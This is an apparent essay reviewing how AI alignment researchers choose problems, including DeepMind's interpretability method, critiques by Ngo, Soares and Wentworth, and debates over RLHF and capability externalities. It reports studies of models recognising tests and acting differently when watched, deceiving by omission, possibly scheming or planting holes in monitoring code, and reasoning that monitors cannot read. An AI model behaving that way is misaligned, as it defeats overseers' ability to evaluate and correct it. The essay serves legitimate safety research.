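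The Sonnet 4.5 audit fits this distinction better than the team's brief account of it suggests. Ten of the 14 vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, and Anthropic found four of those by looking for concepts that became more active in its tests over the course of training. One of the four, labelled "Fake or suspicious content", was among the two vectors that most broadly increased bad behaviour in a second, longer kind of audit. The other came from a pair of prompts that anyone could write in a minute. So the sparse autoencoder helped with discovery, but Google DeepMind is right that it did not clearly beat a much simpler method at changing the model's behaviour, as the field had hoped it would.

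The team cut back the work because the benefits didn't seem to justify the whole field's effort. It doubts it could have confidently reached this conclusion from the accuracy scores, which kept improving. It still likes some projects, such as using sparse autoencoders to look for evidence of scheming.

### Focused and exploratory projects

The team calls a project *focused* when a researcher works from a theory of change to a proxy task and then tries to solve it. The fine-tuning problem in the table was one such project. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang kept the same goal throughout, but they tried several methods that failed and changed datasets before they found a method that worked. That method removes the internal directions for unwanted concepts during training.

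In an *exploratory* project, researchers follow their curiosity and use a proxy task at the end to check what they found. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin wanted to know what a model learns from being trained to reason step by step, so they compared a model before and after this training. The main differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the model goes back to check its work. They guessed that the original model could already do this but did not do it at the right times. To test this, they had the original model write the reasoning while the trained model occasionally signalled it to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance.

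An exploratory project has no fixed target, so the team recommends starting in a *robustly useful setting*, one that shares important features with future systems and looks valuable from several points of view. Examples include models that reason at length and real cases of deception by models on the market. Tiny models and models specially trained to misbehave don't qualify because they may have quirks that won't carry over, so the team wants a stronger justification for studying them. It also recommends new settings, where easy discoveries remain.

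The researcher should then set a deadline. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. If by then she has found nothing she can test, she can set one more deadline, but should then move on. Moving on can mean trying another approach to the same problem, and some work, such as designing new kinds of model, needs longer than two weeks. The team often suggests that people early in their careers choose a tentative proxy task at the start and reconsider it after a few days.

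Lindsey works more loosely. His team of five takes an interesting question or behaviour and tries whatever comes to mind until they understand it. He finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. Even the Sonnet 4.5 result began with someone wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. In another of his projects, the researchers started with the question "What is the Assistant?" and worked for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent its assistant character. They asked only afterwards whether strengthening it would make the model harder to manipulate.

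A strict two-week rule with one extension might well have ended that project too early. The DeepMind team accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if Lindsey's colleagues had started with proxy tasks. It attributes their success partly to unusually good judgement about which threads to follow, and partly to seeing new models and private training data before almost anyone else, which made them likely to find something interesting. A doctoral student usually lacks that access and may not know yet whether she has the judgement. The two-week rule seems more useful to her than to Lindsey, although she may have to lengthen it if each experiment takes a week.

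### What the argument depends on

The team separates the beliefs its argument depends on from those it doesn't. The argument depends most on the beliefs that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps and that researchers who get regular feedback make more progress for the same effort. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, but says it would still want close feedback if AGI were 20 years away. It also thinks AGI could arrive in two to five years, and gives extra weight to work that would be ready by then. Someone confident that AGI is far off could reject the urgency and still use most of the method.

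A researcher who cares more about science than about AGI could also keep part of the method. She would have less use for a North Star, but would still need objective tests of whether her explanations were true. The method would be weakened more if the first dangerous systems turned out to be very different from today's language models, because tests on current models would then be poor proxies. The team replies that such a difference would undermine nearly all experimental safety research, and that nobody knows which basic science would apply to those systems either.

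The team offers the Sonnet 4.5 case as a clear illustration of lessons from many projects, so the argument doesn't depend on it. The argument also doesn't require full reverse-engineering to be impossible. The team calls that work one bet among several and says only that one more researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. That claim is partly about neglectedness, for which the evidence is thin. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability, while Wiblin counted hundreds in the field as a whole. This fits the team's impression that most colleagues prefer curiosity-driven science, but the categories are loose, and the team admits it is hard to tell whether reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded.

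People can also accept the method without accepting the team's choice of problems, so the team published the two separately. In *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, the Google DeepMind team avoids plans that need a complete or highly certain explanation of a model, because it thinks interpretability is bad at providing one. The areas it finds promising include the following.

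- Explaining suspicious behaviour. If a model puts a security hole in important monitoring code, its developers need to know whether it was scheming or confused. A researcher can gather evidence about a single incident far more easily than she can prove that a model is safe in general.
- Monitoring models cheaply. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads activations the model has already computed, so a company can afford to run it on every response and save costlier checks for the ones it flags.
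- Understanding long reasoning. Most existing methods explain how a model produces one word, but an answer may depend on thousands of earlier words chosen partly at random. One approach restarts the reasoning 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, to see how much the sentence changes the chance of a correct answer. The team considers this area extremely neglected.
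- Comparing a model before and after training, which can tell safety researchers what their technique actually changed.
- Using a model's internals to influence what it learns. Here the method has to beat the obvious alternative of finding better data, and companies would have to alter their training systems to use it.

The team would also like some people to make today's models safer in ways that real users adopt, even without a clear link to AGI, in case its own views are wrong. It advises caution about some important problems. For example, future models may reason in strings of numbers that nobody can read, which would defeat any safety check that relies on reading their reasoning. The team thinks replacing such checks is a high priority, but it can't tell which of today's experimental models resemble the ones that will matter.

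### When a proxy stops tracking its goal

*Goodhart's law* holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Proxy tasks are vulnerable to this because researchers deliberately optimise for them. Suppose a team tests a lie detector on examples where a model writes "I should lie now" before lying. The detector could get a perfect score by looking for such admissions, yet miss every lie from a model that plans its deception more carefully. The DeepMind team warns about this problem and advises researchers to keep trying to break their own tests, try them on different data, and replace any that no longer track the North Star.

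Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the method but thinks this advice is incomplete because it doesn't tell a researcher how to know when a proxy has stopped tracking its target. He considers this the central open problem in the framework.

The Sonnet 4.5 audit gives a partial answer. Anthropic's scenarios were themselves proxies for how the model would behave in real use, and they came under suspicion because the score was surprisingly good and the model kept saying that it was in a test. Anthropic acted on the same warning with its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage that Simon Willison quotes, it declined to publish full results from an older set of scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes, because the model had recognised them and Anthropic no longer trusted them to represent real situations. But developers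 can't rely on a model to say when it recognises a test. In one Sonnet 4.5 scenario, the model's ordinary reply didn't mention testing, yet suppressing its recognition of the test still changed its behaviour.

A researcher can also build a case in which she knows the right answer. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently in tests. Because the researchers created the difference, they can check whether a technique for suppressing a model's recognition of tests brings out the behaviour they trained in. These artificial models are somewhat less realistic, and the DeepMind team doesn't count them as robustly useful settings. A technique that worked on both artificial and more realistic models would be more convincing than one that worked on only one kind.

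Critics have also objected to judging two kinds of work by a single standard. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that interpretability researchers take on the extra burden of working with a model's internals but must compete with methods that don't. Projects then survive if they improve a metric, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. His example is a recent technique in which one language model describes another's activations in words. These explanations may be useful, but they can include thoughts that the activations don't contain, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the explanation. He would prefer researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

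The DeepMind team replies that a test can measure understanding, as the search for a hidden goal does, and that a project aimed at understanding doesn't have to beat rival methods as long as it makes surprising predictions that come true. This answers the charge in principle. But the team also thinks most discoveries about today's models have little direct value for safety and matter mainly as evidence about which methods work. It insists that projects that aim to provide such evidence be compared with simpler methods, so Yogesh's worry probably applies to much of the work the team recommends.

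Understanding models has sometimes been useful in ways that no safety test would have detected. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several cases, including the discovery of induction heads (parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns), which led to better designs for a different kind of model. These gains made AI more capable, which many safety researchers would consider a drawback. Still, they support keeping some people on open-ended work. The team agrees that a fraction of the field should do it, though its members disagree about how large that fraction should be. Richard Ngo, a critic, goes further and doubts that anyone could name in advance the theory of change for a major breakthrough.

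Later audits suggest that the problem in the team's main example was a good choice. Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on a later model and also used interpretability to investigate isolated cases in which the model had deceived people by omission. The difficulty has since grown. In its 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations could apparently distinguish most tests from real use. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour, but any estimate of these effects can only be as good as the method used to see what a model does when it doesn't recognise a test.

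## Starting from the deepest open questions

Richard Ngo, who has worked on safety at DeepMind and governance at OpenAI, thinks this way of choosing problems steers people away from the research that matters most. In a comment on Google DeepMind's case for the method, he objected to its emphasis on theories of change, comparative advantage and work that proves useful within ten years. He wrote that important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity, and that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for the greatest breakthroughs in advance. Newton could hardly have predicted how understanding mechanics would change the world, especially before he had the theory or if he had considered only plans he thought would work within a decade.

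If Ngo is right, a student who insists on tracing every step from her research to a reduction in risk will reject some of the most valuable projects open to her. She will also reject many worthless ones, which have no visible path to use either. Newton is a selective example, because we remember him for having succeeded. A missing theory of change is a weak reason to drop a fundamental question, but she still needs some other way to tell good questions from bad ones.

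### Politics, engineering and science

Ngo also complained that much of the field makes marginal improvements that could never solve misalignment. He said most of it seemed to be aiming to produce persuasive memos for politicians. When Rohin Shah challenged him, Ngo conceded that he had combined two complaints. The first was that some people have stopped trying to make models more aligned and work mainly towards political outcomes. The second was that others do try, but approach it as engineers, asking whether a technique will work in the near term.

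Ngo wants more people to approach alignment as scientists. For him, two signs of this are that the work could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that, if it succeeds, people will know in advance that it has solved the problem. He thinks the DeepMind team's project to stop models from acting differently in tests could become part of an engineering process for fixing misaligned models, or it could drift into gathering evidence to convince politicians and company leaders.

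His position is milder than the complaint suggests. He puts the chance of catastrophe below 50% and doesn't believe that everyone will die unless somebody works out intelligence from first principles. But he believes people have to attempt something principled to be confident that their contribution is positive. By that standard, agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability are roughly the only parts of AI safety that seem reliably good to him. He can't tell whether model testing, training from human feedback or most governance work helps, harms or makes no difference.

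### The part that plans leave out

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI names a specific difficulty and goes through current research proposals to explain why he thinks the field neglects it. His criticism doesn't depend on breakthroughs being unforeseeable.

Soares calls the difficulty the *sharp left turn*. At some point a system becomes generally capable, and its abilities start to work in many kinds of new situations. He expects its alignment to carry over much less well, so that many of the good properties its developers had established would break. *wonder about the hard parts of the alignment problem* offers an analogy from evolution. The sex drive was an excellent way of getting humans to pass on their genes until they became capable enough to invent condoms. The drive had not changed, but it no longer produced the result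 that evolution had selected it for.

Progress measured on today's models may not carry over to more capable ones. A technique might make a model honest in every available test only because the model isn't yet capable enough to find a lie that would benefit it. The technique would then fail when people most needed it. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares says that working out how to aim a powerful system at anything at all looks harder to him than deciding where to aim it. He adds that people misread his pessimism. He is pessimistic largely because almost nobody seems to be working on the parts of the technical problem he considers central and unavoidable, not because he thinks the problem is extraordinarily difficult.

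One proposal Soares criticised was *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check, for instance because somebody has tampered with their cameras. Soares suspected that the reporting component would fail just as the system became powerful. A defender of the plan replied that this amounted to saying the researchers might not solve ELK, which they already knew. The defender found Soares's arguments about why alignment is hard too vague to engage with, but acknowledged that Soares might fairly think the same of the hopes for ELK.

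Neither could settle this by experiment, because the sharp left turn is a prediction about systems that didn't exist. The speed of progress has some bearing on the question, because slower progress gives developers more chances to notice alignment failing and fix it. Ngo, though sympathetic to MIRI, wrote in 2026 that Paul Christiano had been right to forecast a much slower rise to superintelligence than MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, originally predicted. But a slower rise doesn't rule out Soares's worry, since abilities can grow steadily and still cross a point at which a particular safeguard stops working.

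### Looking where the light is

John Wentworth, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), offers two explanations for why researchers would avoid the hard parts. He compares these researchers to the drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

The first is selection. Suppose two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of funding. Alice works on ELK, learns why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, and produces small but tangible results. He and his funders can see that he is making progress, so he continues, although nobody can easily measure whether his work makes human survival more likely. If this happens across a field, most of the people who remain will be working on easy problems, whether or not those problems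 matter.

The second explanation is about how an individual researcher thinks. Carol also takes up ELK, and realises that tampering with sensors could make some failures undetectable. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all, but she sees nowhere to begin and within seconds is thinking about something easier. Later, she may justify this by saying that the full problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, that she is making useful marginal progress, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider whether her choice is justified, because the people around her treat her work as useful. Talking her out of one justification does little good if she can find another.

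Wentworth proposes recruiting people who can see a way into the hard problems. He thinks this takes roughly the skill of a postdoctoral physicist, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He blames the field's reliance on student effective altruism clubs for bringing in too few such people. He would also like the newcomers to form a largely separate community, so that their colleagues reward progress on the hard problems.

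Wentworth makes the large assumption that most of the field is searching under the streetlight, working on problems because they are easy, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. He acknowledges that the selection effects he describes would fill the field with easy problems even if those were the right ones. A critical reviewer of the post thought that much of what he called streetlighting was correct prioritisation by tractability, and accused him of getting checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of people in the MATS programme. An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference Wentworth praised, also thought his blanket dismissal was silly. The organiser wrote that frightening demonstrations may not be deep science, but they probably do more to influence policy.

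In terms of effective altruism's formula, Wentworth thinks Bob's problem has no importance, however tractable it is, while the reviewer thinks many such problems have some importance. Bob could apply the DeepMind team's test for a proxy task, which is to ask whether success would bring the hard problem closer to a solution. Wentworth and the reviewer disagree more about the answers they expect than about the test itself.

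People may also avoid fundamental work for a simpler reason. MIRI pioneered agent foundations and then more or less declared defeat, and a commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* thought this had convinced many people that any such approach was doomed. If so, they may have judged the whole approach by one organisation's despair rather than flinched from its difficulty.

### Goals that hide the way to themselves

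The AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman make a more general argument in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They accept that objectives work well for modest aims, but say that the steps towards an ambitious goal often look nothing like the goal, so anyone who judges each step by how close it seems to the goal will reject the ones she needs.

Their best-known evidence comes from a simulated robot in a maze, where heading towards the exit led into dead ends. A program bred the robot's controllers over many generations. It solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs when it favoured controllers that finished closer to the exit, and in 39 of 40 when it favoured controllers that ended up somewhere new, regardless of how close that was to the exit. Stanley and his colleagues also ran a website, Picbreeder, where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourite variations.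 Stanley found a car while breeding from a picture of an alien face, because the eyes had turned into wheels. If he had been trying to breed a car, he would have had no reason to pick the face.

A proxy task could mislead a researcher in the same way that distance from the exit misled the robots. She might reject an odd result about how models learn because it doesn't improve her lie detector, even though a later theory of deception would need it. But searching for novelty has limits too. The maze's walls restricted where the robots could go, so a program that kept looking for new places would eventually reach the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, the robots could wander away indefinitely, and searching for novelty rarely worked either. Research on intelligence is also unbounded, and a doctoral student can spend a year on an unproductive direction.

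If the argument is sound, it also counts against Soares and Wentworth, because solving the hard part of alignment is about as ambitious an objective as anyone could set. A more favourable reviewer of Wentworth's post liked its account of flinching but similarly thought that people with good research taste could do excellent work by following their curiosity, without directly trying to solve the problem. So a student who wants to work on fundamental questions has to decide whether to start from the difficulty that worries her most or the phenomenon that puzzles her most.

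### Choosing without a visible use

Researchers who start from the deepest open questions usually build their own model of the problem first. They ask what the threat is, what people know about how trained models and agents work, and what each existing approach assumes about the danger. Some approaches will then look irrelevant to them. They should be wary of choosing among the rest by personal fit alone, because a project with no bearing on the problem is worthless however well it suits them. Neglect isn't a sufficient reason to choose a project either, since some ideas are neglected because they are irrelevant.

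Next, she can list the constraints that any solution must meet. A plan to keep a powerful AI in a sealed environment, for example, must meet at least two. The seal must hold, so that the AI can affect the world only through a few chosen channels, and those channels must still provide enough value to justify the danger. Most such plans probably fail one or the other, since a tighter seal makes the system less useful. A plan that deals with both deserves more of her attention. For interpretability, she might require that a method reveal whether a model is deceiving people and what goal it is pursuing. She can then discuss her list with the people doing the research, which may change their minds or hers.

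The list can also produce a thesis topic. If the student works out why each of several plans would fail and finds the same missing idea behind all the failures, that idea is a good candidate. In 2015, Soares described a similar approach at MIRI, which was to imagine a much easier version of the problem and look for the parts that nobody would know how to solve even then. If the student couldn't say how to give a system a goal even with unlimited computing power, she would have found a gap in understanding.

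The student then has to avoid being either too concrete or too abstract. Someone who catalogues the neurons of one language model will at first learn about language models in general, but after a while she will learn only about that model. Someone who sets out to formalise how algorithms can contain and interfere with one another may eventually reach AI, but perhaps long after anyone needed the answer. The best project is the narrowest one that would still be enough to solve alignment. Which project that is depends on how the student thinks AI works and will develop. If language models need only more scale to become dangerous, a general theory of how minds represent the world will arrive too late. But she may learn little about dangerous systems from years spent on the details of today's models if those systems will work very differently.

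This method has a weakness in that a researcher's own project will nearly always look well balanced to her, because she is judging it by the model that led her to it. Showing the list of constraints to other researchers partly remedies this. As another remedy, Ngo recommends publicly stating the beliefs behind a decision, and later acknowledging if they prove wrong or if the reasons have changed. He also advises people to choose as if on behalf of many others in a similar position, and to favour topics that reward deep investigation over those that seem helpful only at the margin.

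Ngo's preferred research includes experiments as well as abstract theory. In his 2026 retrospective, which *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* summarises, he argues that science advances through insightful new concepts that together form a new way of describing a subject. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team objected that some of his recommendations would hold science back, for instance by restricting the questions people could ask. Ngo replied that he wanted no such restriction. He praised experiments on *grokking*, which researchers investigated because it puzzled them. In grokking, a network that has only memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule after much more training.

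A new organisation shows what a less solitary version of this work might look like. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reports that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a group that works on alignment theory, have founded a non-profit called Sequent to pursue a portfolio of under-resourced ideas. Its founders explain in *Sequent* that they want principled reasons to expect a model that behaves well in training and tests to behave well on large tasks out in the world. These could come from a better science of deep learning, or from mathematical guarantees about particular ways of supervising AI. The founders accept that they will probably have to settle for much less than certainty. Their question is close to the one Soares said almost nobody was asking, and it is specific enough for a thesis. (Some researchers also value theory as something for AI systems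 to build on when they do research themselves.)

### Replies to the case for fundamental work

Shah replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from the kinds of approaches Ngo calls marginalist or engineering, so anyone who thinks they could succeed here should lean towards them. That general pattern doesn't show that alignment is a typical problem. Shah's stronger point was that several current lines of engineering work, including reading models' written reasoning for signs of trouble and controlling models that might be misaligned, could each make the difference between catastrophe and survival, even though we might not be able to tell in advance that they would work. This directly answers Ngo's charge that such research could not solve misalignment.

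Shah also argued that Ngo's views were an odd combination. Shah thinks the chance of success in a complex situation usually follows an S-shaped curve, so effort matters most when the outcome is in doubt. Engineering work that improves the odds of success by a tenth would raise a 50% chance to about 52.4%, but a 1% chance only to about 1.1%. Someone who thinks doom is nearly certain can reasonably dismiss such improvements, but Ngo doesn't think that. Shah's argument would fail if nobody could tell improvements from changes that make things worse, and this seems close to Ngo's real view. Ngo said that relying on engineering meant relying on luck, and that engineering could easily do harm. Shah agreed that any part of the field, including the scientific part, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but thought engineering reduced risk substantially on average.

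Wei Dai, who has long written about the philosophical side of AI safety, raised a different objection. He agreed that curiosity drives important discoveries, but thought it had also been the main driver of AI progress until commercial motives took over in the last few years. He would therefore hesitate to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity, partly because solving only the problems that companies can see may hasten the release of unsafe systems. Ngo's premise also supports this objection. If Newton couldn't foresee how people would use mechanics, a student can't foresee how people will use a theory of intelligence, and some of those uses may be dangerous.

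Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that the rise of deep learning put this on hold in favour of scores that were easier to measure. He admitted that this explanation is easy to construct in hindsight. It also leaves open whether fundamental science does good more reliably than tinkering. A commenter on his retrospective contrasted atomic physics, whose effects on humanity have been mixed, with penicillin and the printing press, which owed more to trial and error. A few chosen examples can't settle the question, but they weaken the claim that deep understanding is safe to pursue however it is used.

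A further objection is that there may be no deep theory to find. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* points out that nearly all progress in deep learning has been empirical, often through crude tricks and intuition, and predicts that alignment will go the same way. Another critic told Ngo that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, and that a subject nobody understands looks just like one that is truly messy. He acknowledged that some fields have never yielded simple laws. An early contributor to agent foundations called it an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy without much connection to current AI systems. That criticism deserves serious attention from students drawn to the subject because it comes from someone who loves the work.

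The DeepMind team's impression that most of its colleagues already prefer curiosity-driven science, even if correct, bears only on what one more researcher should do. Ngo could accept it and still be right that breakthroughs rarely begin with a theory of change. A surplus of curiosity-led work also needn't mean a surplus of work on the hardest questions. Hundreds of people could be exploring whatever interests them inside language models while very few study why good behaviour in training should persist when models become much more capable. A student choosing between those two topics should count the people working on each separately.

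## Avoiding research that speeds up AI or its release

A student can solve an important, neglected problem and still leave the world in more danger. Suppose she finds a way to make a model follow instructions more closely. This also makes the model a better product, so the company earns more, trains the next model sooner and leaves everyone less time to prepare. Some researchers therefore think she should subtract a topic's possible harm from its possible good. Critch's low score for robustness already includes such a subtraction.

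Dan Hendrycks has written mainly about safety research that makes AI more capable. Wei Dai worries about safety research that removes a company's reason to delay a release, even if the research doesn't make the model more capable.

### Safety gained relative to capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use the term *capabilities externality* for the amount by which safety research also makes AI systems more capable in general. In their view, greater capability can help or harm, since a more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage if someone directs it maliciously or people lose control of it. They compare this to people, who can be knowledgeable and quick-witted without being honest or kind.

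Many safety scores rise whenever models get better at everything, so a higher score may not show that the research did any good. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike a model's training data. Among the models they compared, those that were more accurate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, tended to detect anomalies better. Building a more accurate model will therefore usually improve anomaly detection too, but the field would have got that improvement anyway.

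Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure a method's effect on its safety goal and on some indicator of general capability, such as ImageNet accuracy. Suppose each extra point of accuracy among ordinary models comes with one extra point of anomaly detection. A method that adds six points of detection and five of accuracy then beats the trend by one point, while a method that adds four points of detection and none of accuracy beats it by four. The second method has done more for safety, even though its detection score is lower. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, and suggest that more cautious researchers avoid raising general capability at all.

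One objection is that some long-term safety problems can't be studied without more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of important problems don't need such models, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build them, because capability research is obviously not neglected. This reply also weakens their case a little, because if thousands of people are already making AI more capable, a safety researcher who does so by accident will usually add little to the total.

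### What the 2022 list says about each area

Hendrycks's 2022 list of research areas includes an analysis of externalities for every entry, and it also covers how far general progress in AI would help with each problem. An area that more capable models will fix by themselves needs less attention from safety researchers. Hendrycks found little evidence that honesty is such an area, since a more capable model may simply be better at lying.

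| Area | Expected effect on general capability | How to keep it small |
|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness (models that don't gain more power than they need) | Negative, because it restricts the model's options | No special effort needed |
| Honesty | Small, though a lie detector could uncover hidden knowledge that makes a model more useful | Study whether a model says what it believes, not whether its beliefs are accurate |
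| Moral decision-making | Small, unless researchers train on what users like | Model lasting values such as wellbeing, using abilities that models already have |
| Robustness to deliberate attack | Negative for images, but attacks written by people seem to improve text models | For text, automated attacks have less effect on ability |
| Calibration | None for many methods, which leave the model's accuracy unchanged | Avoid scores that mix calibration with accuracy |
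| Interpretability | None at the time | Leave out general studies of how ability grows with scale |
| Cooperation between AI systems | Possibly large, if the systems become better at games in general | Give them a disposition to cooperate, and avoid skills that would help them collude |
| Forecasting tools for political leaders | Uncertain | Discourage the work if it starts to improve general reasoning |

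These entries show that a small change in how a student defines her project can change its side effects a good deal. Work on making models truthful can include ordinary capability research, though it sounds like pure safety work, because a model can become more truthful by knowing more facts, as well as by judging its own confidence better or no longer lying. Hendrycks therefore prefers honesty as the goal.

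Externalities can also appear later. Hendrycks wrote in 2022 that interpretability had not helped anyone improve models, but the discovery of induction heads later led to better model designs. Even research without externalities can be hard to get adopted. Power-averseness makes models less valuable, especially in war, and Hendrycks questions whether any military would want it.

### Direct and diffuse effects

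Hendrycks and Mazeika turned their approach into a questionnaire called an *x-risk sheet*, which researchers can fill in for a safety paper. They first explain how the work should reduce existential risk, then describe its *direct effects* and *diffuse effects*. Direct effects are the dangers, weaknesses or kinds of failure the work addresses. Diffuse effects are improvements to background factors, including a company's safety culture, the cost of adding a safety feature, the quality of monitoring tools, and standards or regulation.

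Hendrycks and Mazeika ask for both direct and diffuse effects because they think accidents in complex systems rarely have a single root cause. If researchers had to link their work directly to one failure, they would have to leave out work that makes many failures slightly less likely. Direct effects correspond closely to direct relevance. Diffuse effects overlap with instrumental relevance, but the sheet has no question about what the researcher learns from the project.

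The authors next describe a future scenario in which the work could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. They tick boxes if the results are fragile, if no practical system is ever likely to do the task much better than people, if the method relies heavily on human reliability, or if it greatly reduces capability or profit. A second group of questions covers externalities. The authors must explain why the work improves safety more than capability, and name a way it could speed up AI or the onset of existential risk. They tick more boxes if the work advances a task that capability researchers already study, helps with general goals such as planning or efficiency, concerns a skill associated with general intelligence in people, or improves safety through other capabilities. No single answer determines whether the work is worthwhile.

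In one of their examples, they assess *adversarial training*, which trains an image model on inputs altered to fool it. The method is unlikely to speed up AI because it lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training much more expensive. But they tick the box for competitive pressure, because these drawbacks kept most companies from using it. Companies may not adopt a safety method that makes their products worse, while a method that improves products may speed up the development of the systems its inventor worries about.

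Another example is *Jiminy Cricket*, a set of 25 text adventure games in which researchers labelled the morality of each action. To run their experiments in a reasonable time, the team modified a popular software library to generate text more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that this contributed to capability research, but they left the relevant box unticked because other tools already gave similar gains. They may well be right, but both worked on Jiminy Cricket, so they had an obvious reason to judge its side effects leniently. Because the team wrote the argument down, outside readers can check it.

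### The dispute over learning from human feedback

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Hendrycks thought that training on people's preferences about everyday tasks had the obvious side effect of making models more capable, because people prefer smarter models.

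Safety researchers did much of the early work on RLHF. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explained that he had thought the simplest plausible way to align a system was to train it to act in ways people rated highly. He expected simple versions to have problems with powerful systems, because people can't always judge consequences and a system might behave well until it could do irreversible damage. He wanted to study remedies, such as debate between AI systems. But most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong once it worked. He developed RLHF partly to change this.

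Christiano began the work at OpenAI in 2017. Geoffrey Irving, who joined that year and was interested in debate, started a larger team that applied the method to language models. By the time Christiano left in 2021, colleagues had begun to use it in products, and OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, according to a Reuters report quoted in the discussion of Christiano's post. They could not recall any other consumer internet application growing as fast.

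Christiano still defended the research. He argued that people usually make progress by solving real problems one at a time, and that nobody could test predictions about how RLHF would fail without first building it. Several more ambitious proposals use the same components. He also thought that RLHF was not very important to companies' profits, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it once it mattered commercially. He thought it unwise to slow AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want, and compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes would stay painful and the public would resist new ones.

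He roughly estimated the harm from his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020. He guessed that this work put him among the 100 people who had sped up AI most, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

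A critic in the comments thought this was far too low. He believed that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, that it had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that RLHF accounted for at least half of its impact. Christiano credited ChatGPT's success mainly to its easy chat interface and to the public's late discovery of how good language models had become. He first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but came closer to accepting it when the critic explained that he was counting total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year, which made the increase only 2–5%.

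They still disagreed about how much ChatGPT's release sped up AGI. Christiano estimated that AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks. The critic thought the new money would go more directly into AGI than most AI investment does, and he feared that more companies in the race would make regulation harder. If RLHF accounts for half of his estimate, it brought AGI four to eight weeks closer.

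They also looked for evidence in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which behaved badly in early 2023. The critic relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and took its behaviour as a sign that alternatives to RLHF couldn't produce a saleable product. The reply was that Sydney repeated itself in ways that even older models without RLHF did not, so Microsoft had probably trained it poorly. The two chatbots differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much RLHF contributed.

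Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that most science and engineering has its effect by making things happen sooner, and that one has to compare the size of the harm with that of the benefit. This answers the objection, but he estimated only the harm, which he put in days. A reader who accepts his figure still has to judge whether the benefit of earlier safety research outweighed that harm.

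Researchers no longer have to decide whether to invent RLHF, which developers in 2025 and 2026 have treated as a routine part of training, along with methods in which AI systems give the feedback or a program checks the answer. Opinions about it still differ. A commenter on Dai's 2025 essay called it the central example of progress on visible problems making hidden ones worse, while Ngo can't tell whether such training helps or harms. Even Christiano wrote in 2023 that improving RLHF doesn't automatically count as alignment research. He wanted a project to address an important failure, for example by training a model to give correct answers when people can't easily check them. A student could apply that condition to a new RLHF project.

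### Problems that leaders can see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) made a broader argument that applies even to work that does not advance AI capabilities. A *legible problem* is one that company leaders and policymakers can understand, so they would probably not deploy an AI system, or allow others to, until it was solved. An *illegible problem* is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they might deploy the system without solving it. Dai acknowledges that problems lie on a spectrum between the two.

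His argument has four steps.

1. Leaders hold back while problems they can see remain unsolved.
2. Solving one of those problems removes a reason to hold back, so they deploy AGI sooner.
3. Researchers then have less time to solve the problems that leaders can't see.
4. Work on highly legible problems therefore has low or even negative value for reducing existential risk.

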